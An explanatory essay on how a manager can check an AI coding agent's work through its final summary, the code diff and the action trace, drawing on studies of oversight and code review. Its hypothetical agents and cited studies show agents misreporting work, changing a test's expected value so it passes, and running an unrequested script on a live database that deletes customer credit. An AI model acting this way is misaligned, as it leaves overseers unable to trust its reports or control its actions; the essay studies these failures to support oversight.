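Most of the six participants hardly used the timeline. Only two ever clicked on it, according to the computer logs, and only one said it had helped them recover. To recover, some compared the map with their memory of it, a method that change blindness makes unreliable. Others noted the time when they left and read the messages that had arrived since. Participants complained that the timeline mostly repeated what was on the wall screens and that they had to keep looking down at the tablet to see it.

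People did not always take in the information in front of them. During one interruption, the link to a radar aircraft failed, and the timeline had a row for that kind of event. Three of the six people with the timeline still tried to request data over the broken link when they returned. Two of those three were the two people who had clicked on the timeline, but they had replayed only a different type of event.

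In a thesis on the same tool, *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, Sasangohar (2009) moved the events from the tablet onto the main map so that commanders would not have to look away. The clearest positive result came from *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), which found that people with an interactive timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. That timeline was on a separate display to the side, so having to look away probably wasn't the only reason for the weak results in 2007. The small number of participants may have mattered more, and Wan and colleagues suspected that their mission was too easy for anyone to need help.

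These studies emphasize speed because a convoy may be about to drive into range of a weapon. The shop manager is rarely in such a hurry, so a timeline that took her an extra half minute to read would still be useful if it helped her find the partly refunded orders.

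## The agent's own summary of its work

The shop manager has no timeline or list of changes. When she comes back from her meeting, she sees the agent's last message, "refund error fixed, all tests passing". If she is busy, she may read nothing else.

The model writes this completion summary the same way it writes everything else, from her instruction and everything that has built up since, including its own commentary. Unless someone has added a separate check, nothing compares the summary with the action log before she reads it.

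An agent's misunderstandings can carry over into its summary. If the model treated part-refunded orders as fully refunded when it edited the code, it will probably treat them the same way when it describes the edit. An instrument reading is different. An altimeter can be wrong, but it works from air pressure, so a pilot who misunderstands the route doesn't affect it. In the CHEX experiments, software picked out changes by rules the researchers had set in advance, whereas the shop's agent made the changes and also chose which ones to mention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has assumed that a designer decides what information the operator gets.

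### What coding agents hand over

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, summarizes its changes after its first run and updates the description of any pull request it has opened, according to GitHub's documentation. It may also list resources it could not access. Copilot then asks for a review, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. Users can also read the session log, but on the command line they need an extra option to see it.

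Claude Code lists background sessions in a table, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a user opens a row to see the full conversation. Claude Code also has a session recap for people who switch away from a session. Qwen Code, a similar tool, has a recap modelled on Claude Code's, and Qwen's *Session Recap Design* describes how it works. After the user has been away from the window for five minutes, Qwen Code has a fast model write a short recap and adds it to the conversation in dim text. That model has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test to check what it writes.

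In long sessions, an agent may be summarising a summary. Claude Code can compact a conversation, replacing earlier messages with a shorter account. When someone resumes a compacted session, the agent works from that account, any messages that weren't compacted, and everything added since. If the account left out the decision about part-refunded orders, the final message may well leave it out too. An orchestrator has a similar problem when it reports on its subagents' work.

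### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a session the final message covers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the public collection they used. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, which records their sessions with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. The study used an earlier release with 355,942 tool calls across 5,851 sessions, 82.9 percent of them from Claude Code. The collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. The contributors are early adopters working on public projects, so the results may not hold for private company code.

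For each session, the researchers compared the agent's stated plan, action log and final message. A language model split the plans into steps and the messages into claims. Software then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and subagents) and OTHER.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message contained four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. The researchers call the remaining 90.6 percent omission.

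They also gave a model only the final message and asked it to list the actions the message implied, without adding others that seemed likely. They scored each list against the log using F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that were listed. The average F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A manager therefore can't treat a thin summary as a sign that the run went badly, because nearly all summaries are thin.

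### Ten actions by hand

Suppose the shop's agent worked without subagents and made only ten tool calls:

1. READ: search the files for "refund"
2. READ: open the code behind the sales report
3. READ: open the existing test
4. WRITE: stop the report counting refunds twice
5. WRITE: drop part-refunded orders from the total
6. EXECUTE: run the tests, one of which fails
7. WRITE: change the expected total in that test
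8. EXECUTE: recalculate twelve months of totals in the database
9. EXECUTE: run the tests again, and all pass
10. READ: look over the finished code

Before starting, the agent said it would read the report code, look up how the payment provider records refunds, correct the count and run the tests. These four steps are classified, in order, as READ, NETWORK, WRITE and EXECUTE.

The final message makes two claims. "Refund error fixed" matches action 4 and "all tests passing" matches action 9, so the agent has mentioned two actions out of ten:

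omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

The other two measures use the longest common subsequence, or LCS. This is the length of the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order, even if other items come in between. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan) = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25

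The log includes READ, WRITE and EXECUTE in the planned order, but the fourth step is missing because the agent never looked anything up.

Repair is positive when the final message resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = [LCS(message, plan) − LCS(message, log)] / (claims in the message)

The message consists of WRITE and EXECUTE, which appear in that order in both the plan and the log, so repair is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If the agent had also claimed to have checked the payment provider's documentation, the message would be NETWORK, WRITE, EXECUTE. The plan contains all three, but the log contains only two, so repair would be (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33.

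Neither divergence nor repair captures the agent's most important decision, which was to drop the part-refunded orders. The plan included a WRITE step and the agent wrote something, so dropping them doesn't count as a departure from the plan.

### When leaving things out does harm

A good summary should omit most of what an agent does. The manager doesn't need a list of the files the agent opened. Adding the agent's first three READ actions to the message would have lowered omission from 0.8 to 0.5. Adding the dropped orders, the altered test and the recalculated months instead would have lowered it by the same amount, but only this second message would help her find the error.

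The scores also depend heavily on length. Each claim can match at most one action, so four claims about a 59-action session can't bring omission below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The study's median omission was 0.949. Even if all four claims were correct, the F1 would be only 0.13, and the median was 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a message covering every action would be as long as the log. Their figures show that final messages are very short compared with the work, but don't measure whether they leave out anything a supervisor needs.

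*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents' reports leave out. Agents worked on 37 software problems in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risks. A language model wrote questions about each run, covering things like failed attempts and unresolved risks. Language models then answered 4,799 of these questions, using either the agent's reports or the full record. They scored 52.0 percent with the reports and 92.7 percent with the full record. The gap was nearly as large (55.3 against 91.4 percent) in a smaller sample of questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

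One agent was working on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. It found that in some setups, a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. A reader could explain when this would happen from the full record, but not from the agent's reports alone.

Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers had missed and estimated that in more than half of cases the agent had mentioned the matter but given too little detail. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a missing fact to a report, readers did no better. Adding the supporting evidence raised readers' scores by about 19 points above the bare mention.

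All the readers were models, and questions written by a model may favour exact details, such as the names of scripts, that a manager does not need. Still, the agents answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly. The manager could learn a lot by questioning the agent, but she would have to think to ask about part-refunded orders.

### Summaries that drift towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, average divergence was 0.357. Divergence made no detectable difference to whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

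Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate repair for 2,327 sessions. The median was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 38.7 percent, so final messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with divergence. The regression slope was 0.771, so completely abandoning the plan, rather than following it perfectly, was associated with about 0.77 more repair, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation was 0.548, where 1 would mean that sessions with more divergence always had more repair. The researchers conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its summary drifts back towards that plan.

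Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the message shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence times the number of plan steps divided by the number of claims, so its ceiling rises with divergence. In the shop example, the ceiling is 0.25 × 4/3, or 0.33, which is the score of the message with the invented documentation check. Controlling for the lengths of the three records left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.731, but didn't remove the ceiling. Repeating the calculation with final messages swapped between sessions would show how much of the slope appears without any drift.

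Some of the drift may also come from how the software sorted plans and messages by their wording but tool calls mainly by the name of the tool. A plan and a message could then look alike just because both are prose. The drift may be real, but its size is uncertain. It is still a reason for the manager not to treat a summary that matches the original plan as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

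### False and overstated claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often agents made claims that the log didn't support. Simple rules settled 45.2 percent of the claims, mostly by looking for a file or command named in the claim. A language model judged most of the rest. The two methods together found no support for 35.3 percent of claims.

The researchers then checked 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of them, but the researchers accepted only 36. In one case they rejected, the agent had reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. The model and the researchers agreed on 55 claims, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered this too low to draw conclusions from the 35.3 percent.

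They call it a lower bound because the model wrongly accepted 37 claims and wrongly rejected only seven. But a claim the log doesn't support could still be true, since a developer may have run the tests somewhere else. The 99 claims also weren't a simple random sample, so the human verdicts on them can't be used to calculate a corrected rate.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had one researcher compare 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work and another verify the results, rather than relying on a model's verdicts. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 100 of those had more than one.

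Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 percent, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page was still requesting 100 results. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check came from the old version, which was still running. The shop's agent made a similar claim when it reported "refund error fixed". It fixed the double counting and the tests passed, but the sales total is still wrong.

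Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analysed 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second public source. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer had visibly objected to something. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58 percent of these episodes, not of all sessions. Where the log showed how an episode was resolved, 91.49 percent of resolutions came after the developer pushed back, and only 2.99 percent came from agents correcting themselves. This is largely to be expected, because the study counted only problems that a developer had raised. It therefore leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, which matter most to someone who wasn't watching.

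Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although objections as a whole became less frequent. The growth was not statistically significant in code-editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Some of it may therefore come from the growing use of command-line agents, where misreporting accounted for 26.66 percent of episodes, compared with 20.36 percent in editors.

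Agents seem to report their work more accurately on small, controlled tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software, each in 18 short runs. It counted runs where the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Five runs with Google's Gemini CLI and two with Claude Code had one of these problems, while most of the other combinations had none. But the scoring relied on counts and fixed lists of phrases, so it would have missed a subtle overstatement such as "refund error fixed".

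Supervisors can probably trust an agent's report of failure more than its report of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the record and found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, agents admitted that they had failed or only partly finished, and the record contradicted none of these.

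### Descriptions that don't match the code

A pull-request description is often the first account of the work that anyone other than the manager sees. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the code changes. Only 406 (1.7 percent) had a serious mismatch.

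That figure is much lower than Yang and colleagues' 37.24 percent, mainly because the method was much cruder. Gong and colleagues scored each pull request on three signals: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. In a sample of 600 pull requests that they had labelled by hand, 74 percent of those the score flagged were real mismatches, but it flagged only 55 percent of all the mismatches. The shop's pull request would probably pass, because the agent mentions tests and has changed a test file.

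The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4 percent, the description mentioned changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0 percent understated how much the agent had changed, and 18.8 percent contained placeholder or generic text.

Developers accepted 28.3 percent of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0 percent of the rest. Some of these pull requests may have had nothing worth merging, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the misleading descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". More than half of the mismatches came from GitHub Copilot, and developers accepted only 3.4 percent of those.

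### What a summary should contain

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success name the file or version it applies to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the evidence, and anything still unverified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest linking a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. For the shop, the final message might read:

> The sales report no longer counts refunds twice. I left part-refunded orders out of the total completely, because the instruction didn't cover them. One existing test failed, so I changed its expected total to match the new result. I also overwrote the last twelve months of totals in the shop's database. All tests now pass, but I haven't compared the new totals with the finance department's figures.

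The message mentions only six of the ten actions, but the manager would see at once that the partially refunded orders are wrong. She would also learn about the database, which she couldn't have done from the diff.

Asking for a better summary may not be enough. Xu and colleagues added different kinds of summary to agents' existing reports and tested readers on facts they couldn't otherwise infer. Scores rose from 1.7 percent to 3.1 percent with an ordinary summary, 28.1 percent with a structured one, and 60.2 percent with one that targeted the kinds of fact reports usually leave out. The targeted summaries were by far the longest, at a median of about 5,700 characters, or roughly two pages. In a separate test that kept total length about the same, rewriting the reports with access to the full record improved scores by about eight points, whether or not the rewrite targeted particular kinds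 of fact.

These experiments used AI models as readers, and Yang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested how their recommendations affect people's decisions. A better format also can't make an agent report a decision it didn't recognise as one. If the shop's agent saw dropping the part-refunded orders as an ordinary part of the fix, it might not mention it even in a carefully structured summary. A specific request in the manager's original instruction might work better, such as asking the agent to list every kind of order that the new total excludes.

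## The code diff

The manager could check the agent's message against the diff. Ordinary software produces the diff from the files, so the agent doesn't choose what it includes. But the diff only compares the files at the start of the run with those at the end. It also covers only the shop's repository, the code and related files whose history the shop keeps.

### What the comparison includes

To compare two versions of a file, a typical diff program finds the longest series of lines that both versions share in the same order. It marks every other line of the old version with a minus sign and every other line of the new version with a plus sign. Part of the diff for the sales report might look like this:

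```
  for order in orders:
-     total = total + order.amount
+     if order.refund == 0:
+         total = total + order.amount
```

The last line does the same thing as the line with the minus sign. It counts as new because the agent indented it and the program compares whole lines. The condition `order.refund == 0` excludes the partly refunded orders.

If S₀ is the state of the repository before the run and Sₙ is its state afterwards, the program calculates

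diff = difference(S₀, Sₙ)

The diff depends only on the first and last states, so any two runs that start at S₀ and end at Sₙ have the same diff. If the agent switches off a check on payments to get a test working, then switches it back on, it has edited the file twice, but the file doesn't appear in the diff. The diff also doesn't show how many times the agent ran the tests, if at all, or whether it considered counting part-refunded orders at their reduced value and rejected the idea.

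The diff omits anything outside the repository, such as the recalculated sales totals, emails the agent sent, and settings it changed on an outside service. It also omits files the shop has told its version-control software to ignore, which often hold passwords and local settings.

A diff also leaves out files that the agent should have changed but didn't. If the shop's tax report has its own copy of the sales calculation, it will still count refunds twice, and the diff won't alert the manager. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) notes that an edit is correct only if it is consistent with facts in other files, which is easy to miss when looking only at the final changes. In its experiments, agents that lacked a fact they needed tended to make up a file or guess a value. How often they reported being stuck varied by model, from every trial to none. A diff doesn't show whether the agent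 guessed a value or looked it up. The paper proposes logging every edit, including those that restore an earlier version.

### An overnight task with a clean diff

Suppose on another evening the manager asks an agent to stop the shop's customer import from creating a second account when an email address differs from an existing one only in capitalization. She reads the diff the next morning.

| What the agent did overnight | What the diff contains |
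|---|---|
| Made the import convert addresses to lower case before looking for an existing account | One added line |
| Wrote a test with two spellings of one address | Nine added lines |
| Ran the tests, which passed | Nothing |
| Wrote a temporary script to merge existing duplicates, keeping the newer account of each pair | Nothing, because the agent later deleted the script |
| Ran the script on the live customer database, merging 214 pairs | Nothing |
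| Deleted the script | Nothing |

The ten added lines are correct, so even an expert who studied them for an hour would find no fault. But in 30 of the 214 pairs, the script deleted store credit along with the older account that held it.

Rejecting the work wouldn't bring the credit back. It would remove the ten lines, so the import would create duplicates again, and the database would stay as the script left it. To find out what happened, the manager needs the action log, which contains the text of the script and the command that ran it. To undo the script's changes, she needs a backup of the database. If the agent saved its work in several commits (snapshots of the repository), one of them might still contain the script, even though the overall diff doesn't.

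She could instead have told the agent to write any change to stored data as a script and leave it in the repository without running it. The diff would then have shown the rule about keeping the newer account, and she could have objected before the rule did any harm.

### The order of the files

Review tools usually sort changed files alphabetically. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli argue in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that this leaves reviewers to work out how the changes fit together. Many reviewers follow the order they are given. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40 percent of their moves were to the next file in the list.

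*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files nearer the end of a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. But comments measure what reviewers do, which *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns isn't the same as how well they review.

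Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of similar length. One file mistakenly left out membership level 2 from a 10 percent discount meant for levels 2 to 4. Another lacked a "break" instruction, which doubled the UK shipping charge. For 56 participants, the discount file came first and the shipping file last. For the other 50, the researchers swapped the two files.

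People were much more likely to find the discount mistake when it was in the first file. Of the 56 people who saw it first, 34 found it (61 percent), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36 percent). For the missing "break", the difference was smaller (52 against 43 percent) and could easily be due to chance. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09.

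Most participants said that position had no influence on whether they found the mistakes (72.6 percent for the discount mistake and 76.4 percent for the missing "break"). A supervisor probably can't rely on noticing that their own attention has dropped.

In the shop's repository, the tests are in a folder called "tests", which comes late in the alphabet, so the test whose expected total the agent changed would be near the bottom of the diff. Reviewers also comment less on test files, wherever they appear.

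### Large changes and scattered clues

In Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and two much larger ones. The code came from an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on, and the researchers had added extra defects to it. Participants found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones.

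Since some defects are harder to spot than others, the researchers also compared how often participants found one type of mistake, passing two values in the wrong order, in small and large changes. Participants found it 76 percent of the time in the small change. They found one example of it in a larger change 36 percent of the time when that was the first large change they reviewed. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may have played a part. But the drop was about as large for the first large change as for the second, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main reason.

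The study also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, by having participants remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from several places (a rank correlation of 0.24). For other defects, the correlation was practically zero. The shop's error is easiest to spot by combining information. The new condition and the new number in the test each look reasonable alone, but together they show that the agent changed the test to fit its own decision.

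Baum and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show related parts of a change together rather than scattered. When each file stayed in one piece, the 18 people in that comparison found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the grouped order and 5.5 with the scattered one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the order could also split files up, the median was higher with the grouped order, but the mean was higher with the scattered one. The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants, so they may have missed a real effect.

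Twenty-six people rated the worse order as more complicated, 13 rated the better order as more complicated, and 11 saw no difference. The ratings show a clearer difference than the defect counts do, but they measure only how complicated each order seemed.

### Splitting a mixed change

Agents often fix one thing and tidy up another in the same run. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether separating such changes helps. They gave 28 developers and students about 100 lines of changes to a version of Pac-Man. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received all the changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each purpose.

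The code contained three planted defects, so each group of 14 could have found 42 in total. The group with one pull request found 20 and the group with two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Review times and answers to questions about the purpose of the changes were also similar.

Splitting the mixed change into separate pull requests did seem to reduce false alarms. Participants with the mixed change reported six problems that weren't real, compared with one for those with separate pull requests (p = 0.03). That result could be a fluke, because there were so few false alarms and the study tested several outcomes without any correction. Participants with separate pull requests also suggested more improvements to the code (19 against 7), but this difference wasn't significant.

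As with the order of changes, the two groups differed more clearly in their opinions than in their results. They gave significantly different ratings of how well the changes were separated and structured, but neither group found significantly more defects. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, however, which di Biase and colleagues wanted to replicate, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long.

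### How people review agents' code

Agents tend to write longer changes than people do. *Position*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, calls for more research on how people work with coding agents. It reports that agents' successful fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with known solutions, were consistently longer than the reference fixes. If size affects reviewers as it did in Baum and colleagues' experiment, they will miss more in these changes.

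Estimates of how often other people review such code differ widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects and found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. The two studies used different samples, so averaging their figures would mean little.

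Both studies also leave out a supervisor's own reading of the diff. If the shop manager opens the pull request under her own name, she is its author, so her reading doesn't count as a review, however careful it is.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.5 times in their main estimate.

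By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, and the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
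|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| An automated review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Someone who approves without comment may have skimmed the code, or may have read every line and found nothing to say. Reviewers also seem to have engaged with AI-written code when they did review it. After the announcement, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, adjusting for size, author and month.

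The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

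These figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been letting through a lot of code that broke things right away, there should have been more reverts. He et al. say the measures could still miss defects, service failures and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

They are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers understood the code. Someone who approves everything unread will have a high merge rate. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a new fix. If the shop's finance department discovers the missing part-refunded orders three months later and a developer corrects the calculation, there is no revert, and the fix comes far too late for a two-week count anyway. The merged customer accounts wouldn't cause a revert either, because the code in that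 diff was correct.

Automated reviewers may also have caught defects that people used to catch. Quality could then stay the same while people understood less and less of the code. Measuring understanding directly would require a test that asks people questions, such as SAGAT.

### Which arrangements help

Keeping changes small has the best support, but the evidence is for changes that were small to begin with. Baum and colleagues didn't divide a large change into parts, and when di Biase and colleagues divided a fairly small one, people didn't find more defects. So there is better evidence for giving the agent smaller tasks than for asking it to split up a large diff afterwards.

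There is good evidence that position matters for one kind of defect, but it doesn't identify the best order. Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the most problematic files first, or having the author tell reviewers where to start. But moving one file up pushes another down, and they didn't test whether either suggestion helps reviewers find more defects overall. Baum and colleagues recommend grouping related parts, making the grouping visible and giving information before the reader needs it, but their experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for signs that reviewers on GitHub already follow other orders, such as the largest change first, but the use of an order doesn't show that it works.

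None of the three experiments used code written by an agent, and the reviewers hadn't set the task. The manager has an advantage over them because she knows what she asked for and can open the files in any order. She might start with the tests. If an expected total has changed there, she would have a reason to ask which orders the agent had removed.

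## The step-by-step record of the agent's actions

If she does ask, the trace can show her the edit that dropped the part-refunded orders, the test that then failed, and the command that recalculated twelve months of totals, which isn't in the diff.

*Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces, describes their contents as decisions, handovers to other agents, tool calls and responses, some of them nested inside others. Part of the shop's trace might look like this:

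```
Step 2 of 4: Correct the refund calculation
   Comment   Refunded orders shouldn't count as sales, so I'll leave them out.
   Edit      sales_report.py
   Result    File saved
   Command   Run the tests
   Result    41 passed, 1 failed
```

The comment is wrong about partly refunded orders, though it sounds sensible and is true of orders that customers returned in full. The line looks no different from the ones around it.

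Agents that use websites show images alongside text. Many split the screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and the live browser on the other. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that this layout forced people to divide their attention between the two. A supervisor who comes back later has screenshots instead of a live browser, and still has to match them to the text.

### Hours of reading

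*SearchAuditor* (2026) studies agents that search for information. The failed runs it examines average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At about three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers considered unguided reading "prohibitively slow" and had a language model suggest where their annotators should look.

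Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of traces with labelled errors, took about 30 minutes to label an agent's run when the task was answering a general question and 40 minutes when it was fixing software. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, brought the total to about two hours per run.

Careful readers often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026) notes that records of coding agents' runs include every action but don't show where an error begins. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused each failure. When two students examined the same run, they named the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators had to give specific reasons for every error they marked, and still agreed only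 moderately (a kappa of 0.538). The annotators for *Failure as a Process* agreed much more, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but they all started from a language model's draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

The annotators in these last three projects also knew that the runs had failed. The manager has a message reporting success, so she has less reason to read the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers said they oversaw work through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

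### A guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace of an agent's actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an open-source Microsoft interface that displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

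In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The researchers then checked the results, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

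In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium task was to compare passes with daily tickets for two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (cost of the annual passes)

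In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. The formula multiplies any error in that estimate by four, so if the estimate for the five-year-old's ticket is $5 too high, the saving comes out $20 too high, and the final answer still looks plausible. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

The agent had made other choices too. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment, which a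 supervisor in a meeting couldn't be.

Ten of the 12 results were wrong, but participants didn't miss all ten errors, because some spotted a problem that the agent then failed to fix. The study can't show how much of the trouble came from the trace, since it had no other display for comparison and participants were handling three tasks at once. How they used the trace is more informative. Nine of the 12 found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many concentrated on the final answer, and several checked further only if something in it looked wrong. Checking this way misses wrong answers that look plausible, such as the aquarium savings and "all tests passing". One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

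### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries to save people from reading everything. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They could still open the full trace. The summaries were:

- a flowchart, with boxes for the agent's main actions and arrows for their order;
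- a paragraph with citations, in which clicking a name or an action brought up the relevant screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Requirements follow from the question, so someone can write them before the run. Assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to predict. For the shop, the requirements might be that the report counts each refund once and that the tests pass. Both would get a tick, but one assumption would be that part-refunded orders don't count as sales. A manager who remembered the finance department's rule would immediately see that this was wrong.

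| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39 percent) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52 percent) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65 percent) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each summary had its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People using the flowchart judged an answer about family hikes in Yellowstone, for example, while those using the specification judged one about gyms near a New York park. The scoring also varied between summaries. Participants could reply that they had too little information to decide. The researchers accepted that reply for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other summaries.

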